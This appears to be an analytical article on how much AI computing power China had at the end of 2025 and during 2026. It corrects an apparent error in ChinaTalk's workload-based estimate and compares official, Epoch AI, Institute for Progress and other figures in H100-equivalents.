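The cross-check is sound in principle because the two methods can go wrong in different ways. If Zakaria had overlooked a large smuggling ring, the count would be too low, but Corvino's estimate would not change, because Chinese companies would still be serving the same number of chatbot users. A match between two precise, independent estimates would be good evidence for both.

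Corvino's estimate is too imprecise for the agreement to show that the two estimates are right, and its last step appears to contain an error that doubles the result. The checks below use ChinaTalk's published inputs, but ChinaTalk did not do the arithmetic.

### The 20% step

In the last step, Corvino divides 558,000 H100e by a whole-fleet utilisation of 20%. ChinaTalk defines this rate as the share of all the chips China has ever purchased that is "doing anything at a given moment". Dividing by this rate gives the size of the whole fleet only if the number being divided is the computing power actually working at a given moment.

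The 558,000 is about twice that amount, because it already includes idle inference chips and a training pool that works for only four months a year. Only 237,000 H100e of inference chips are working at a given moment. Spread evenly over the year, Corvino's training work would occupy another 34,000. At 20% utilisation, the fleet would be

$$\frac{237{,}000 + 34{,}000}{0.20} \approx 1.4 \text{ million H100e}$$

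| Whole-fleet utilisation | Fleet as published (from 558,000) | Fleet from working chips (271,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

After the correction, even the lowest rate that Corvino considers plausible gives slightly less than 2.8 million. A rate of 9.7% would give 2.8 million.

The original step would be correct if the 20% meant the share of purchased chips in service, whether or not they are busy. The other 80%, about 2.2 million H100e, would then be in transit, in reserve, in unfinished clusters or in data centres without customers. Part of Corvino's explanation fits this reading, since Corvino mentions chips in transit and clusters still ramping up. But Corvino also mentions training hardware that sits idle between runs, which the 128,000 H100e training pool already includes.

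It is hard to see how so many chips could be out of service. Deliveries in progress explain only a small part. The figures for Huawei chips, H20s and smuggled chips imply that China acquired a little over 900,000 H100e in 2025. Even if testing new chips took six months, the upper end of King's estimate, only about 460,000 H100e, or a quarter of China's computing power, would have been out of service in December. Most of the remaining chips would have to be almost idle in data centres.

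### Chips bought and chips rented

Corvino counts only chips that China has purchased, but Zakaria's 2.84 million includes about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. The natural comparison is with the 1.8 million inside China. Corvino's published figure is about 50% higher than that, and the corrected figure of 1.4 million is about 25% lower.

The corrected figure does not contradict Zakaria's count, but the two estimates no longer match closely. If 271,000 H100e are working in a fleet of 1.8 million, whole-fleet utilisation is 15%, which is within Corvino's range.

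The true gap is probably larger, because some of the work in Corvino's estimate runs on chips rented abroad. Corvino did not separate workloads by location, and suggested that demand figures could help estimate how much computing power Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. If a third of the work runs abroad, the rest uses about 180,000 H100e in China, which at 20% utilization implies a fleet of only 900,000.

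Corvino's estimate could also cover owned and rented chips together. In that case, only 9.5% of Zakaria's 2.84 million H100e would be working at a given moment. The rented chips alone could do nearly four times as much work as Corvino found in China's entire AI industry. Companies don't usually rent chips and leave them idle, so either Zakaria's figure for rentals is much too high or Corvino's figure for workloads is much too low.

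### The range around the supply-side estimate

Zakaria's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e is the sum of the ranges of the four parts, which makes it too wide if the parts' errors are independent and partly cancel.

A common approximation for independent errors is to take the distance from each central estimate to the end of its range, square the distances, add them up and take the square root. In thousands of H100e, with the parts in the order legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and remote access, the distances down and up are

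$$\sqrt{68^2 + 259^2 + 344^2 + 426^2} \approx 610$$

$$\sqrt{107^2 + 893^2 + 196^2 + 774^2} \approx 1{,}200$$

Subtracting the first result from 2.84 million and adding the second gives a range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million. The same method gives 1.4 to 2.7 million for the three parts inside China. These ranges are rough, partly because the estimates for smuggling and remote access have much longer upper tails than lower ones.

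The errors may not be independent. Epoch AI faced a similar problem in its study of smuggling, which split 2025 into periods before, during and after the H20 ban. Drawing a separate random figure for each period and adding them up made the range for the year artificially narrow, so Epoch AI added a random factor shared by all three.

Some of Zakaria's errors could also be linked. If Chinese companies wanted advanced chips more than the press reports suggest, they probably both smuggled and rented more of them. Other errors would offset each other, because a chip that smugglers took from a Malaysian data centre to China can no longer be rented in Malaysia. Since we don't know which links are stronger, 2.2 to 4.0 million is a reasonable working range, though it is somewhat too narrow if most of the errors are in the same direction.

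The published ranges are so wide that the two estimates were almost bound to agree. Corvino's range runs from 1.9 to 5.6 million and overlaps nearly all of Zakaria's. If Corvino had estimated 2 million or 4.5 million, each estimate would still have been inside the other's range.

### What a close match can prove

The central figures are much closer together than the ranges required, but this depends on the choice of 20%. The published calculation would have given 3.7 million H100e at 15% and 2.2 million at 25%. Even the midpoint of Corvino's range of 10% to 30% depends on convention. The arithmetic mean is 20%, but the geometric mean is about 17%, which would give 3.2 million.

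There is no sign that Corvino chose 20% to produce a match, since both writers say they compared results only at the end. But any workload estimate between about 285,000 and 850,000 H100e, in place of the 558,000, would match Zakaria's count of 2.84 million at some rate within the 10% to 30% range. The match is therefore weak evidence that Corvino estimated the workloads correctly.

The two results are also closer than the precision of either method can explain. If both methods are sound, and 2.2 to 4.0 million and 1.9 to 5.6 million are fair 90% intervals, the estimates would typically differ by 25% to 30% and would come within 2% of each other only about one time in 25. The closeness is therefore mostly luck, and a difference of 20% would have supported ChinaTalk's estimate nearly as well.

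A match is evidence against a very large error in one of the two totals. On the same assumptions, a match within 2% would be extremely unlikely if Corvino's method overestimated tenfold. But if the method overestimated by 50%, such a match would still be more than half as likely as it would be if the method were unbiased. The agreement is therefore weak evidence on whether China has 2, 3 or 4 million H100e.

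Large errors can also cancel within a single estimate. Corvino's figures for tokens and for tokens per chip were both low, and the two errors largely cancelled. The totals also matched despite the apparent doubling in the last step, which is a more direct reason not to rely on the agreement.

### Idle data centres and rationed services

Better evidence on how many chips are in use would make the demand-side estimate more useful. Chinese reports give many utilisation rates, but these measure different things. The business news site 虎嗅网 lists five meanings of the term in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), including the share of racks that hold equipment, the share of installed equipment that is switched on, and how heavily the chips are loaded. Only some of these resemble Corvino's rate. The share of racks that hold equipment, for example, doesn't measure how many of China's chips are idle,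 because an empty rack contains no chips.

The reports of idle hardware go back to early 2024. In early 2025, ChinaTalk summarised two long articles from the Chinese magazines Caijing and TMTPost about why China had too much computing power and too little at the same time. During the AI boom of 2023, many companies and local governments had bought chips because they believed owning them would guarantee a profit, but many lacked the skills to run them. A director at Alibaba Cloud described "fake" clusters of 10,000 chips, in which companies had spread the chips over several data centres, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each.

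By 2024 many companies had given up developing their own large models, and demand for inference was not yet growing fast enough to fill the gap. In September 2024, renting Nvidia chips in the cloud was cheaper in China than in the United States, despite the export controls. According to TMTPost, China's AI data centres delivered 1.7 billion card-hours (one AI chip for one hour) in the first half of 2024, of which customers used 560 million, or about a third. Some technical experts at Chinese companies expected the surplus to last until about mid-2025.

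By spring 2026, China's leading AI companies were short of chips. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reports that major model developers and cloud providers were slowing down services, limiting access and raising prices. According to an AI-generated digest published with the article, Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work over the Spring Festival holiday to free computing power for its models, and Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package in April. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on a ten-day trip that included several prominent AI companies, also concludes that shortages are holding Chinese AI back.

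DIGITIMES reported in May that Alibaba's chief executive had said "there isn't a single card on our servers that is idle". The remark was meant to reassure investors about heavy spending, and it probably means that Alibaba has found a use for every chip. It does not show that every chip is busy at all hours.

Some weaker chips went underused in July despite a shortage of advanced computing power, according to Liang (2026) in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*. Liang blames incompatible software, poor coordination between suppliers and customers, and poor scheduling of the available chips.

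Location makes the problem worse. Under the national programme Eastern Data, Western Computing, local governments in western China subsidised data centres to take advantage of cheap electricity. According to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, many of these sites lacked fast network connections, skilled staff and local customers. Some are only 20% to 30% utilised, against an official goal of more than 60%. 虎嗅网 cites one western centre designed for about a thousand chips. Its racks were less than half full, and its installed servers were less than 30% utilised.

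The mismatch persisted in November 2026. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* quotes Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, as saying at a conference that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". Zheng said that training needs large clusters while inference can use small groups of chips, and that systems strained at peak hours sit idle at other times. A manager at Tencent's financial cloud business said at the same conference that demand was growing three times as fast as supply.

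The highest estimate of idle capacity is the least useful here because, as 虎嗅网 objects, it lumps AI data centres together with ordinary ones. That estimate, mentioned in a JPMorgan report, is that up to 80% of China's data centres may be idle, which looks like the reverse of Corvino's 20%. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and call the idea that "China is empty" a lazy assumption. They found high vacancy, which they trace to the industry's history of serving many small customers, but also a shortage of AI capacity.

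### Which utilisation rates are plausible

The most relevant national utilisation figure covers 2025, and ChinaTalk's count stops at the end of that year. 虎嗅网's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) cites the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, as reporting that about 1.4 billion of some 3.8 billion card-hours supplied were used, or 36.8%. The article also cites an estimate from a research institute belonging to the server maker Inspur that average utilisation at China's AI data centres is about 30%.

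The academy's figure appears to leave out most of China's chips. About 434,000 chips running continuously for a year would supply its 3.8 billion card-hours, but Zakaria's count includes more than 4.7 million chips inside China. Even allowing for chips that arrived during the year, the academy's figure can cover only a small part of that total. It may include only the capacity that data centres offer for sale and omit the chips that technology companies use themselves, which are probably in use more of the time.

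Utilisation also differs widely between operators, which an average does not show. According to TMTPost, 40% to 60% is a reasonable rate for public clouds and 25% to 40% for government clouds, while organisations with private computing resources generally use no more than 5% of them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, says that centres led by local governments or state-owned investors most need to improve. But it also describes a centre in Ningbo that has run at more than 80% since it opened in January 2023.

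The same report's standard for a good training cluster is 40% to 50% of its chips' theoretical peak speed. Every chip in such a cluster may be in use all day, so anyone who reads 40% as the share of chips in use would wrongly conclude that more than half were idle.

A rough estimate of the whole fleet has to give large technology companies a lot of weight. Caijing projected that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would invest more than 130 billion yuan in 2024, while two state telecom companies planned to invest 84.5 billion. It also found at least 27.5 billion in local government projects. The three technology companies made up more than half of the total, even without ByteDance and Huawei, which publish no comparable figures. Not all of this money went on chips, but the figures suggest that large technology companies own at least half of the computing power in China.

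Suppose they own exactly half the chips, and 40% to 70% of those are working at any given moment, as Corvino assumes for inference. Suppose also that the rate for the other half is 20% to 37%, where 20% is the low end for western data centres and 37% is the academy's figure. The average across both halves is then 30% to 53%. If 10% to 25% of all chips have not yet started running, utilisation of the whole fleet is about 23% to 48%, with a middle value of about 35%.

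These inputs are guesses too, especially the ownership shares, but they suggest that Corvino's 20% is somewhat low and that 10% is very unlikely for the end of 2025. Idle chips also tend to be weaker, so the rate should be higher when measured in H100e than in number of chips.

A higher rate widens the gap between the two estimates. At 35%, a fleet of only about 770,000 H100e, less than half of what Zakaria counted inside China, could do Corvino's 271,000 H100e of continuous work. Even at 23%, the fleet would need to be only 1.2 million, below the domestic count's low end of 1.4 million. If 35% of the 1.8 million H100e in China were working, they would do about 640,000 H100e of work, more than twice Corvino's total, not counting work on rented chips.

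The discrepancy more likely comes from the workload total. Nearly all of that total depends on guesses about how much people, companies and the state use AI, whereas three-quarters of the domestic chip count comes from sales and production estimates. Many Chinese-made chips also perform below their H100e rating, so the same work takes more of them than Corvino's method accounts for. Until someone measures the workloads better, the case for 2.8 million H100e depends on Zakaria's evidence about sales, smuggling and rentals, and Corvino's result adds little support.

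## How does the figure compare with official and later estimates?

Published totals for China's AI compute range from about 1 million to nearly 5 million H100e, mostly because they cover different dates and count different things. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is for the end of 2025 and includes smuggled and rented chips. China's industry ministry counts computing facilities in China, while Epoch AI's ownership data at first left out smuggled chips as well as rented ones. The two largest totals date from the last quarter of 2026.

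### China's official figures

The ministry reports AI computing capacity in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of operations per second. Its figures are 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 and 1,882 EFLOPS in a report from April 2026. Converting them into H100e depends on the length of the numbers, since a chip usually does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

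$$\frac{1{,}590 \times 10^{18}}{989 \times 10^{12}} \approx 1.6 \text{ million H100e}$$

The April figure comes to 1.9 million. If the ministry used 8-bit operations, both results would be half as large, about 800,000 and 950,000.

The ministry probably counts 16-bit operations. It can't be counting standard 32-bit operations, because an H100 performs only about 67 trillion of those per second. At that rate, 1,590 EFLOPS would equal 24 million H100e, more than the leading designers had sold worldwide. The case against 8-bit operations is weaker. Counting those would give China less than the combined low ends of Zakaria's ranges for legal imports and Chinese-made chips (955,000 H100e), but an official survey could miss enough chips to explain the difference.

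At 16 bits, the official figure for the end of 2025 is 12% below the 1.8 million H100e that Zakaria counted inside China, and 17% above Zakaria's total of 1.37 million for legal imports and Chinese-made chips alone. The ministry may therefore be counting some smuggled chips, perhaps unknowingly, or older and smaller chips that Zakaria left out. Operators could also have reported planned or inflated capacity, as some did during the 2023 building boom.

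If the ministry does use 16-bit operations, its figure supports the domestic part of ChinaTalk's count better than Corvino's workload estimate does, but it can't be used to check the million rented chips.

The second official figure is higher than the first by 292 EFLOPS, or about 295,000 H100e. If the April report describes the end of March, China added that much in three months. Huawei alone could account for a large part of the increase. Epoch AI estimates cumulative 910C sales of 907,000 by the end of March, compared with 650,000 in Zakaria's count three months earlier. The difference comes to about 195,000 H100e. This comparison is rough because new chips take months to go into service and Epoch AI may have revised its earlier figures.

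A much smaller official figure is the target for China's National Unified Computing Power Network, a programme to pool computing power across the country. The programme aimed to deliver more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by the US think tank CSIS. At 16-bit precision, this would be about 300,000 H100e. But the target covers only one programme, and the ministry's figure for AI capacity at the end of 2025 was five times as large.

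### China's share of the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), published the day before Zakaria's article, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google owned about 5 million H100e, or roughly 25%. These figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100e, of which Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million.

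Epoch AI's estimate agrees with ChinaTalk's count when both cover the same chips. Epoch AI included only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, and left out smuggled and rented ones. The same parts of ChinaTalk's count add up to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of 20 million. Since ChinaTalk took most of these numbers from Epoch AI, the agreement shows only that their arithmetic is consistent.

Epoch AI changed its ownership data twice in the following weeks, according to its record of changes. On 15 April it removed about 1 million H100e of Oracle's chips that it had counted twice, which made the ownership total consistent with its separate sales data. On 30 April it added smuggled chips. Adding its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e to the 1.16 million gives 1.8 million H100e, or about 9% of the world total.

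ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e is a seventh of the world total. It counts the compute China has access to, including chips rented from companies such as Oracle. A list of owners would credit those rented chips to the United States or other countries. The 1.8 million H100e inside China are about one-eleventh of the world total.

Epoch AI later used trade records to estimate that, since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Its *Geopolitics of AI* summarises this result, from October 2026. The method relies on nearly all advanced AI chips passing through Taiwan for packaging, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, so customs records can show where they go next. A chip smuggled through Malaysia could still be counted in the wrong country's total.

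何 reports that China's share was about 18% by number of chips. The average AI chip that went to China therefore had about half the computing power of the average chip that went elsewhere. Export limits and China's dependence on weaker models explain the difference.

### The estimates from late 2026

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that China had access to 4.6 million H100e and forecast 8.8 million for 2027. The figures appear in ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a report in the South China Morning Post. Like ChinaTalk, the institute counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. It put remote access at 1 million H100e in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. (That this equals ChinaTalk's total for everything is a coincidence.)

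Remote access in 2026 is almost exactly what Zakaria estimated for the end of 2025. The whole difference between 2.8 and 4.6 million therefore comes from chips inside China, which doubled from 1.8 to 3.6 million.

The institute expects about 65% of China's computing power in 2027 to come from US-designed chips. Zakaria's count put the share at 68% in 2025, so the forecast implies that China's dependence will hardly change even as its total triples. The remaining 35% would be about 3.1 million H100e of Chinese-designed chips, up from 0.9 million at the end of 2025. Huawei's expected 880,000 in 2026 would leave about 1.3 million of that increase for its competitors in 2026 and all Chinese makers in 2027. That looks optimistic next to Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028 with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

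The forecast for rented chips also looks doubtful, because it predates two new obstacles. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia has begun to restrict rentals to Chinese customers by imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its partners. Ten days later, the US licensing rule for remote access took effect. Even before either measure, Everlyn and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected much slower growth in a related figure, the data-centre capacity that Chinese technology giants lease abroad. They forecast that it would double between 2026 and 2029, while the institute expected remote access to almost triple in about a year.

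Konstantin Pilz and Khan published another estimate in December 2026. They put the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad at 670,000 B300-equivalents, about a third of all the computing power China can use. The total is therefore about 2 million B300e. At 2.3 to 2.5 H100e per B300e, this converts to:

- 1.5 to 1.7 million H100e rented abroad
- 3.1 to 3.4 million H100e inside China
- 4.6 to 5.0 million H100e altogether

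Pilz and Khan's figure and King's lower bound for rented chips in May are both 670,000, but in different units. King's is in H100e, and Pilz and Khan's represents more than twice as much compute.

The table compares the totals by date and coverage. The H100e figures for the ministry assume 16-bit operations.

| Estimate | Date described | Published figure | H100e | Smuggled chips | Rented abroad |
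|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, chip count | end of 2025 | 2.8 million H100e | 2.8 million | included | included |
| ChinaTalk, workloads | about the end of 2025 | 2.8 million H100e | 2.8 million | included | unclear |
| Industry ministry | end of 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.6 million | unclear | apparently excluded |
| Industry ministry | reported April 2026 | 1,882 EFLOPS | 1.9 million | unclear | apparently excluded |
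| Epoch AI, ownership | end of 2025 | just over 5% of world total | just over 1 million | excluded at first | excluded |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 4.6 million H100e | 4.6 million | included | included |
| Institute for Progress | 2027, forecast | 8.8 million H100e | 8.8 million | included | included |
| Pilz and Khan | late 2026 | 670,000 B300e rented, about a third of the total | 4.6 to 5.0 million | probably included | included |

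The two later estimates agree on the total but not on where the chips are. The Institute for Progress estimates about 0.6 million fewer H100e abroad than Pilz and Khan do, and a few hundred thousand more in China.

### How much of the increase is growth?

The Institute for Progress's later estimate of China's total is about 1.8 million H100e higher than ChinaTalk's. Some of the difference must be real growth, because Chinese companies kept acquiring chips in 2026. The rest would come from differences in counting methods.

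Grunewald, the co-author of the CNAS smuggling paper, made a forecast that helps to separate the two. Grunewald expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300e in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000, excluding rented chips. At 2.4 H100e per B300e, the central forecast breaks down as follows:

| Source | Share | B300e | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally imported Nvidia H200s | about 60% | 192,000 | about 460,000 |
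| Huawei chips made in China | about 25% | 80,000 | about 190,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad through proxies | about 15% | 48,000 | about 115,000 |
| Total | | 320,000 | about 770,000 |

Adding 770,000 H100e to ChinaTalk's 2.84 million brings the total to 3.6 million and accounts for a little under half of the increase. Even adding the top of Grunewald's interval, about 1.4 million H100e, would bring the total to only 4.3 million.

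Much of the remaining million could still be growth if Grunewald underestimated Huawei's 2026 output. Epoch AI's estimate is 880,000 H100e, about 690,000 higher than Grunewald's, and using it brings the total to 4.3 million. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's median adds 210,000 and gives 4.5 million, close to the institute's 4.6 million. With these substitutions, more than four-fifths of the increase is growth, and about 0.3 million comes from differences in method.

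But the Institute for Progress may not have counted Huawei's output that way. An earlier estimate by the institute, cited by the Hudson Institute, another US think tank, put Huawei's 2026 production at only 62,000 to 160,000 B300e, or roughly 150,000 to 380,000 H100e. If the institute kept that range, most of the unexplained million must come from larger legal imports, more smuggling or a higher starting point for 2025.

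The legal imports are also uncertain, because Grunewald's forecast depends on Nvidia delivering hundreds of thousands of H200s, none of which had shipped by the end of January. Without them, the calculation using Epoch AI's Huawei and smuggling figures would reach only about 4.1 million.

Epoch AI's trade data offer a rough check on the higher totals. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Starting from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, that rate would give about 32 million by the middle of 2026, and China's 10% share would be 3.2 million. This is close to both late estimates for compute inside China but well above the ministry's 1.9 million from April, and new chips could hardly have closed that gap by the summer. Either the ministry's count leaves out many chips or the 10% share is too high for 2026.

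Pilz and Khan attribute more of the increase to rented chips. Their estimate for remote access is 0.5 to 0.7 million H100e higher than ChinaTalk's, and their estimate for the stock inside China is 1.3 to 1.6 million higher. New contracts such as ByteDance's with Aolani and Tencent's with Oracle make some growth in rentals likely. If ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 was too high, as the known contracts suggest, the true growth was even larger.

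China's share of the world's computing power could fall even as its total grows. If world capacity grows 2.6-fold during 2026, it will reach 52 million H100e, and China's 4.6 million will be about 9%, down from 14% a year earlier. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts average growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, China's share would fall to 7%.

### How far ahead is the United States?

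Published ratios of American to Chinese computing power run from about 7 to 1 up to 31 to 1. They measure different things:

| US lead | Estimate | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | Epoch AI, October 2026 | computing power that has gone to each country since 2022 |
| 8.1 to 1 | Pilz and Khan, December 2026 | computing power by the country of its users |
| 11 to 1 | Pilz and Khan, December 2026 | computing power by the location of the chips |
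| 16 to 1 | Institute for Progress, October 2026 | computing power for training |
| 31 to 1 | Institute for Progress, earlier | new computing power in 2026 without US exports to China or smuggling |

Pilz and Khan's two ratios differ mainly because of remote access. Leaving out the rented third of China's computing power would raise the US lead from 8.1:1 to about 12:1 if the American total stayed the same. The published ratio is 11:1, so the American total must fall by about 10% when Pilz and Khan count by location, which is plausible because American companies also use chips in other countries.

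Epoch AI's ratio of 72% to 10%, or about 7 to 1, is also based on location, so it should be compared with Pilz and Khan's 11 to 1. Part of the gap arises because Pilz and Khan's estimate is more recent, and 何 reports that the US share of newly acquired computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. But a few months of faster American growth would not raise the lead from 7 to 11, so the two estimates probably also differ on how many chips are in China.

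The 16-to-1 ratio must apply to something narrower than total computing power. Sixteen times the institute's own figure for China would be 74 million H100e, more than the whole world is likely to have at the end of 2026. Comparing it with the 8.1-to-1 ratio would therefore wrongly suggest that the estimates differ by a factor of two.

The Institute for Progress's 31-to-1 ratio covers only one year's new chips and assumes that the US government blocks all exports and that nobody smuggles any. A ratio of total stocks is lower because it includes the Nvidia chips China has already bought and, if chips are counted by user, the ones it rents. The Hudson Institute cites figures that imply an even higher ratio of between 43 and 111 to 1, with American production of 6.89 million B300e in 2026 against Huawei's 62,000 to 160,000.

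OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly as much compute as ChinaTalk counted in all of China. Google owned 5 million, 1.8 times ChinaTalk's total for China including rented chips.

### Checks from buildings and power

AI chips need buildings, electricity and cooling, which are harder to hide than sales. For their SemiAnalysis study, Everlyn and colleagues added up capacity building by building and found that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centres. The United States will have 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026. The Chinese total excludes another 20 gigawatts that have a delivery date and about 30 more that have only been announced. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the delivered capacity and rents nearly all of it.

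Most of these buildings were not designed for AI, and SemiAnalysis has not yet separated out the AI share. The United States has 2.3 times as much data-centre power as China, a far smaller lead than any of the ratios for computing power. American data centres use more of their space for AI, and their chips do more work per watt. The total is also hard to verify, since earlier estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

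*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's study of Huawei's large campus in Inner Mongolia, which used commercial satellite images. Rooftop cooling equipment gives an indication of the power used inside, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI identified the type, size and number of cooling units and estimated how much heat they could remove.

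It excluded one of the campus's three zones because its roofs had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The four remaining buildings have a combined capacity of 286 megawatts for computing equipment. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around moving fans suggested that buildings were in use, and Epoch AI concluded that three of the four were running.

Because the images cannot show which chips are inside, Epoch AI inferred them from Huawei's sales at the time, allowing four months between sale and use. It estimated about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, which together equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

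The Horinger campus holds about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March, which makes the lowest estimates of Huawei's output harder to believe. If Huawei had made only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, as the US Commerce Department estimated, Horinger would hold the equivalent of more than half a year's production. Epoch AI also found two other Chinese sites that are probably as large or slightly larger. This evidence is limited because Epoch AI used its own sales estimates to infer which chips are in the racks, and some of the chips date from 2026.

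The study also helps test whether China's data centres could power the chips ChinaTalk counted. If the four buildings have equal capacity, the three in use have about 215 megawatts, or 2,650 watts per H100e, compared with about 1,100 for OpenAI's chips. At Horinger's rate, the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted inside China would need 4.8 gigawatts, a fifth of the 24 gigawatts in the SemiAnalysis count. The Institute for Progress's 3.6 million would need 9.5 gigawatts, or two-fifths. The true needs are uncertain because H20s use more power per H100e than most chips, while smuggled H100s and B200s use less. China has enough data-centre capacity for either total, so this test doesn't show which is more accurate.

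Three sites the size of Horinger would provide about 240,000 H100e, or 13% of ChinaTalk's domestic count. The rest would have to be in smaller or undiscovered data centres. That is plausible in an industry that developed by serving many small customers, but it means satellite studies of the largest campuses can confirm only a small part of the total.

On smuggling, SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1,100 to 1,400 watts per H100e, that would be 1.1 to 1.4 million H100e, about twice Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling up to the end of 2025. Some of the chips probably arrived in 2026, and the figure could include chips that Nvidia sold before the restrictions applied to them. If most of the chips were smuggled, they would account for much of the million H100e that Grunewald's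 forecast leaves unexplained.

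## What can China do with this computing power?

Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ greatly in the models they can train and the number of people they can serve. In April 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and ChinaTalk disagreed about how much this matters for China. Huang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that China already had enough computing power to train a model like Mythos, which Anthropic had just withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. He argued that companies can make up for any weakness in Chinese chips by connecting four or ten times as many, because energy in China is practically free.

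ChinaTalk replied with two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100e:

| Chips | Nvidiana | Huaweiopolis |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced, such as Blackwells | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Middle tier, such as H100s or 910Bs | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| Older or weaker, such as H20s | 650,000 | 6.5 million |
| Total | 1.55 million | 7 million |

In ChinaTalk's view, Nvidiana could train and serve the next generation of leading models, but Huaweiopolis could not, no matter how many chips it added. China's own stock looks more like Huaweiopolis's. The 4.7 million chips Zakaria counted inside China average about 0.4 H100e each, compared with 0.3 in Huaweiopolis and 1.3 in Nvidiana. The chips Chinese companies rent abroad tend to be more powerful.

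### What cheap energy can replace

Huang's argument works best for a single training run. A run needs a certain number of operations, and a developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them or running them longer. Huang also said that 7-nanometre chips, which Chinese factories can make, are essentially as good as Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100. He said developers trained most of today's models on Hopper chips. The 910C's rating of 0.77 H100e roughly supports the comparison, at least on paper.

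Energy may be even less of a problem than Huang suggested. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that Huawei's new Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy per token in inference as Nvidia's GB300, although it takes about three 950DTs to match one GB300. The older 910C uses about three times as much energy per token as the 950DT.

But cheap energy does not help a company that cannot get chips, and a memory shortage limits how many Huawei can make. Huang said that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips, but ChinaTalk points out that this category includes the controllers in cars and washing machines. Huang also credited Huawei with shipping "millions" of chips, while Epoch AI estimates 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026.

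### Number formats

According to ChinaTalk, Hopper chips can't calculate at less than 8-bit precision, while Blackwells can also calculate with 4-bit numbers at about twice the speed. A total based on 8-bit operations therefore understates Blackwells' capacity for any work that tolerates 4-bit precision.

ChinaTalk's follow-up article gives the B200's dense 8-bit speed as about 10 petaFLOPs (10,000 trillion operations per second), which would make it worth five H100s. Zakaria's count uses a ratio of 2.5, which implies about 4.9 petaFLOPs, so the follow-up probably used the chip's 4-bit speed or an 8-bit figure that assumes sparsity. The mistake doesn't affect ChinaTalk's argument, and five would be about the right ratio in a total based on each chip's fastest format.

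ChinaTalk also writes that developers are training newer models with 4-bit numbers, but DeepSeek has done so only in part. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it introduced 4-bit numbers after the main training run, for the model's expert weights and part of its attention system. During training, its software converts these numbers to 8 bits without loss and uses the existing 8-bit code. The 4-bit weights save memory and speed up the finished model, but much of the training arithmetic still uses longer numbers.

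A more basic problem with China's 910C chip, Cunningham notes, is that it does not natively support FP8, the 8-bit format DeepSeek uses to train its models. DeepSeek can run finished models on the 910C by converting them to 8-bit integers. But if a developer has to train in 16-bit numbers, the chip is worth only about 0.4 of an H100 training in 8-bit numbers. The Ascend 950 series does support FP8.

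### Memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, often matters more than arithmetic in inference. To write one token, a chip reads the model's active weights and does only two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. The H20 can read about 4.0 terabytes a second and the H100 about 3.35, so measured by bandwidth China's H20s are worth

$$1{,}495{,}352 \times \frac{4.0}{3.35} \approx 1.8 \text{ million H100s}$$

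Measured by operations, they are worth only 0.22 million H100-equivalents. The table includes the same comparison for the 910C, using the figure of 3.2 terabytes a second from *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on scientific computing with Ascend chips.

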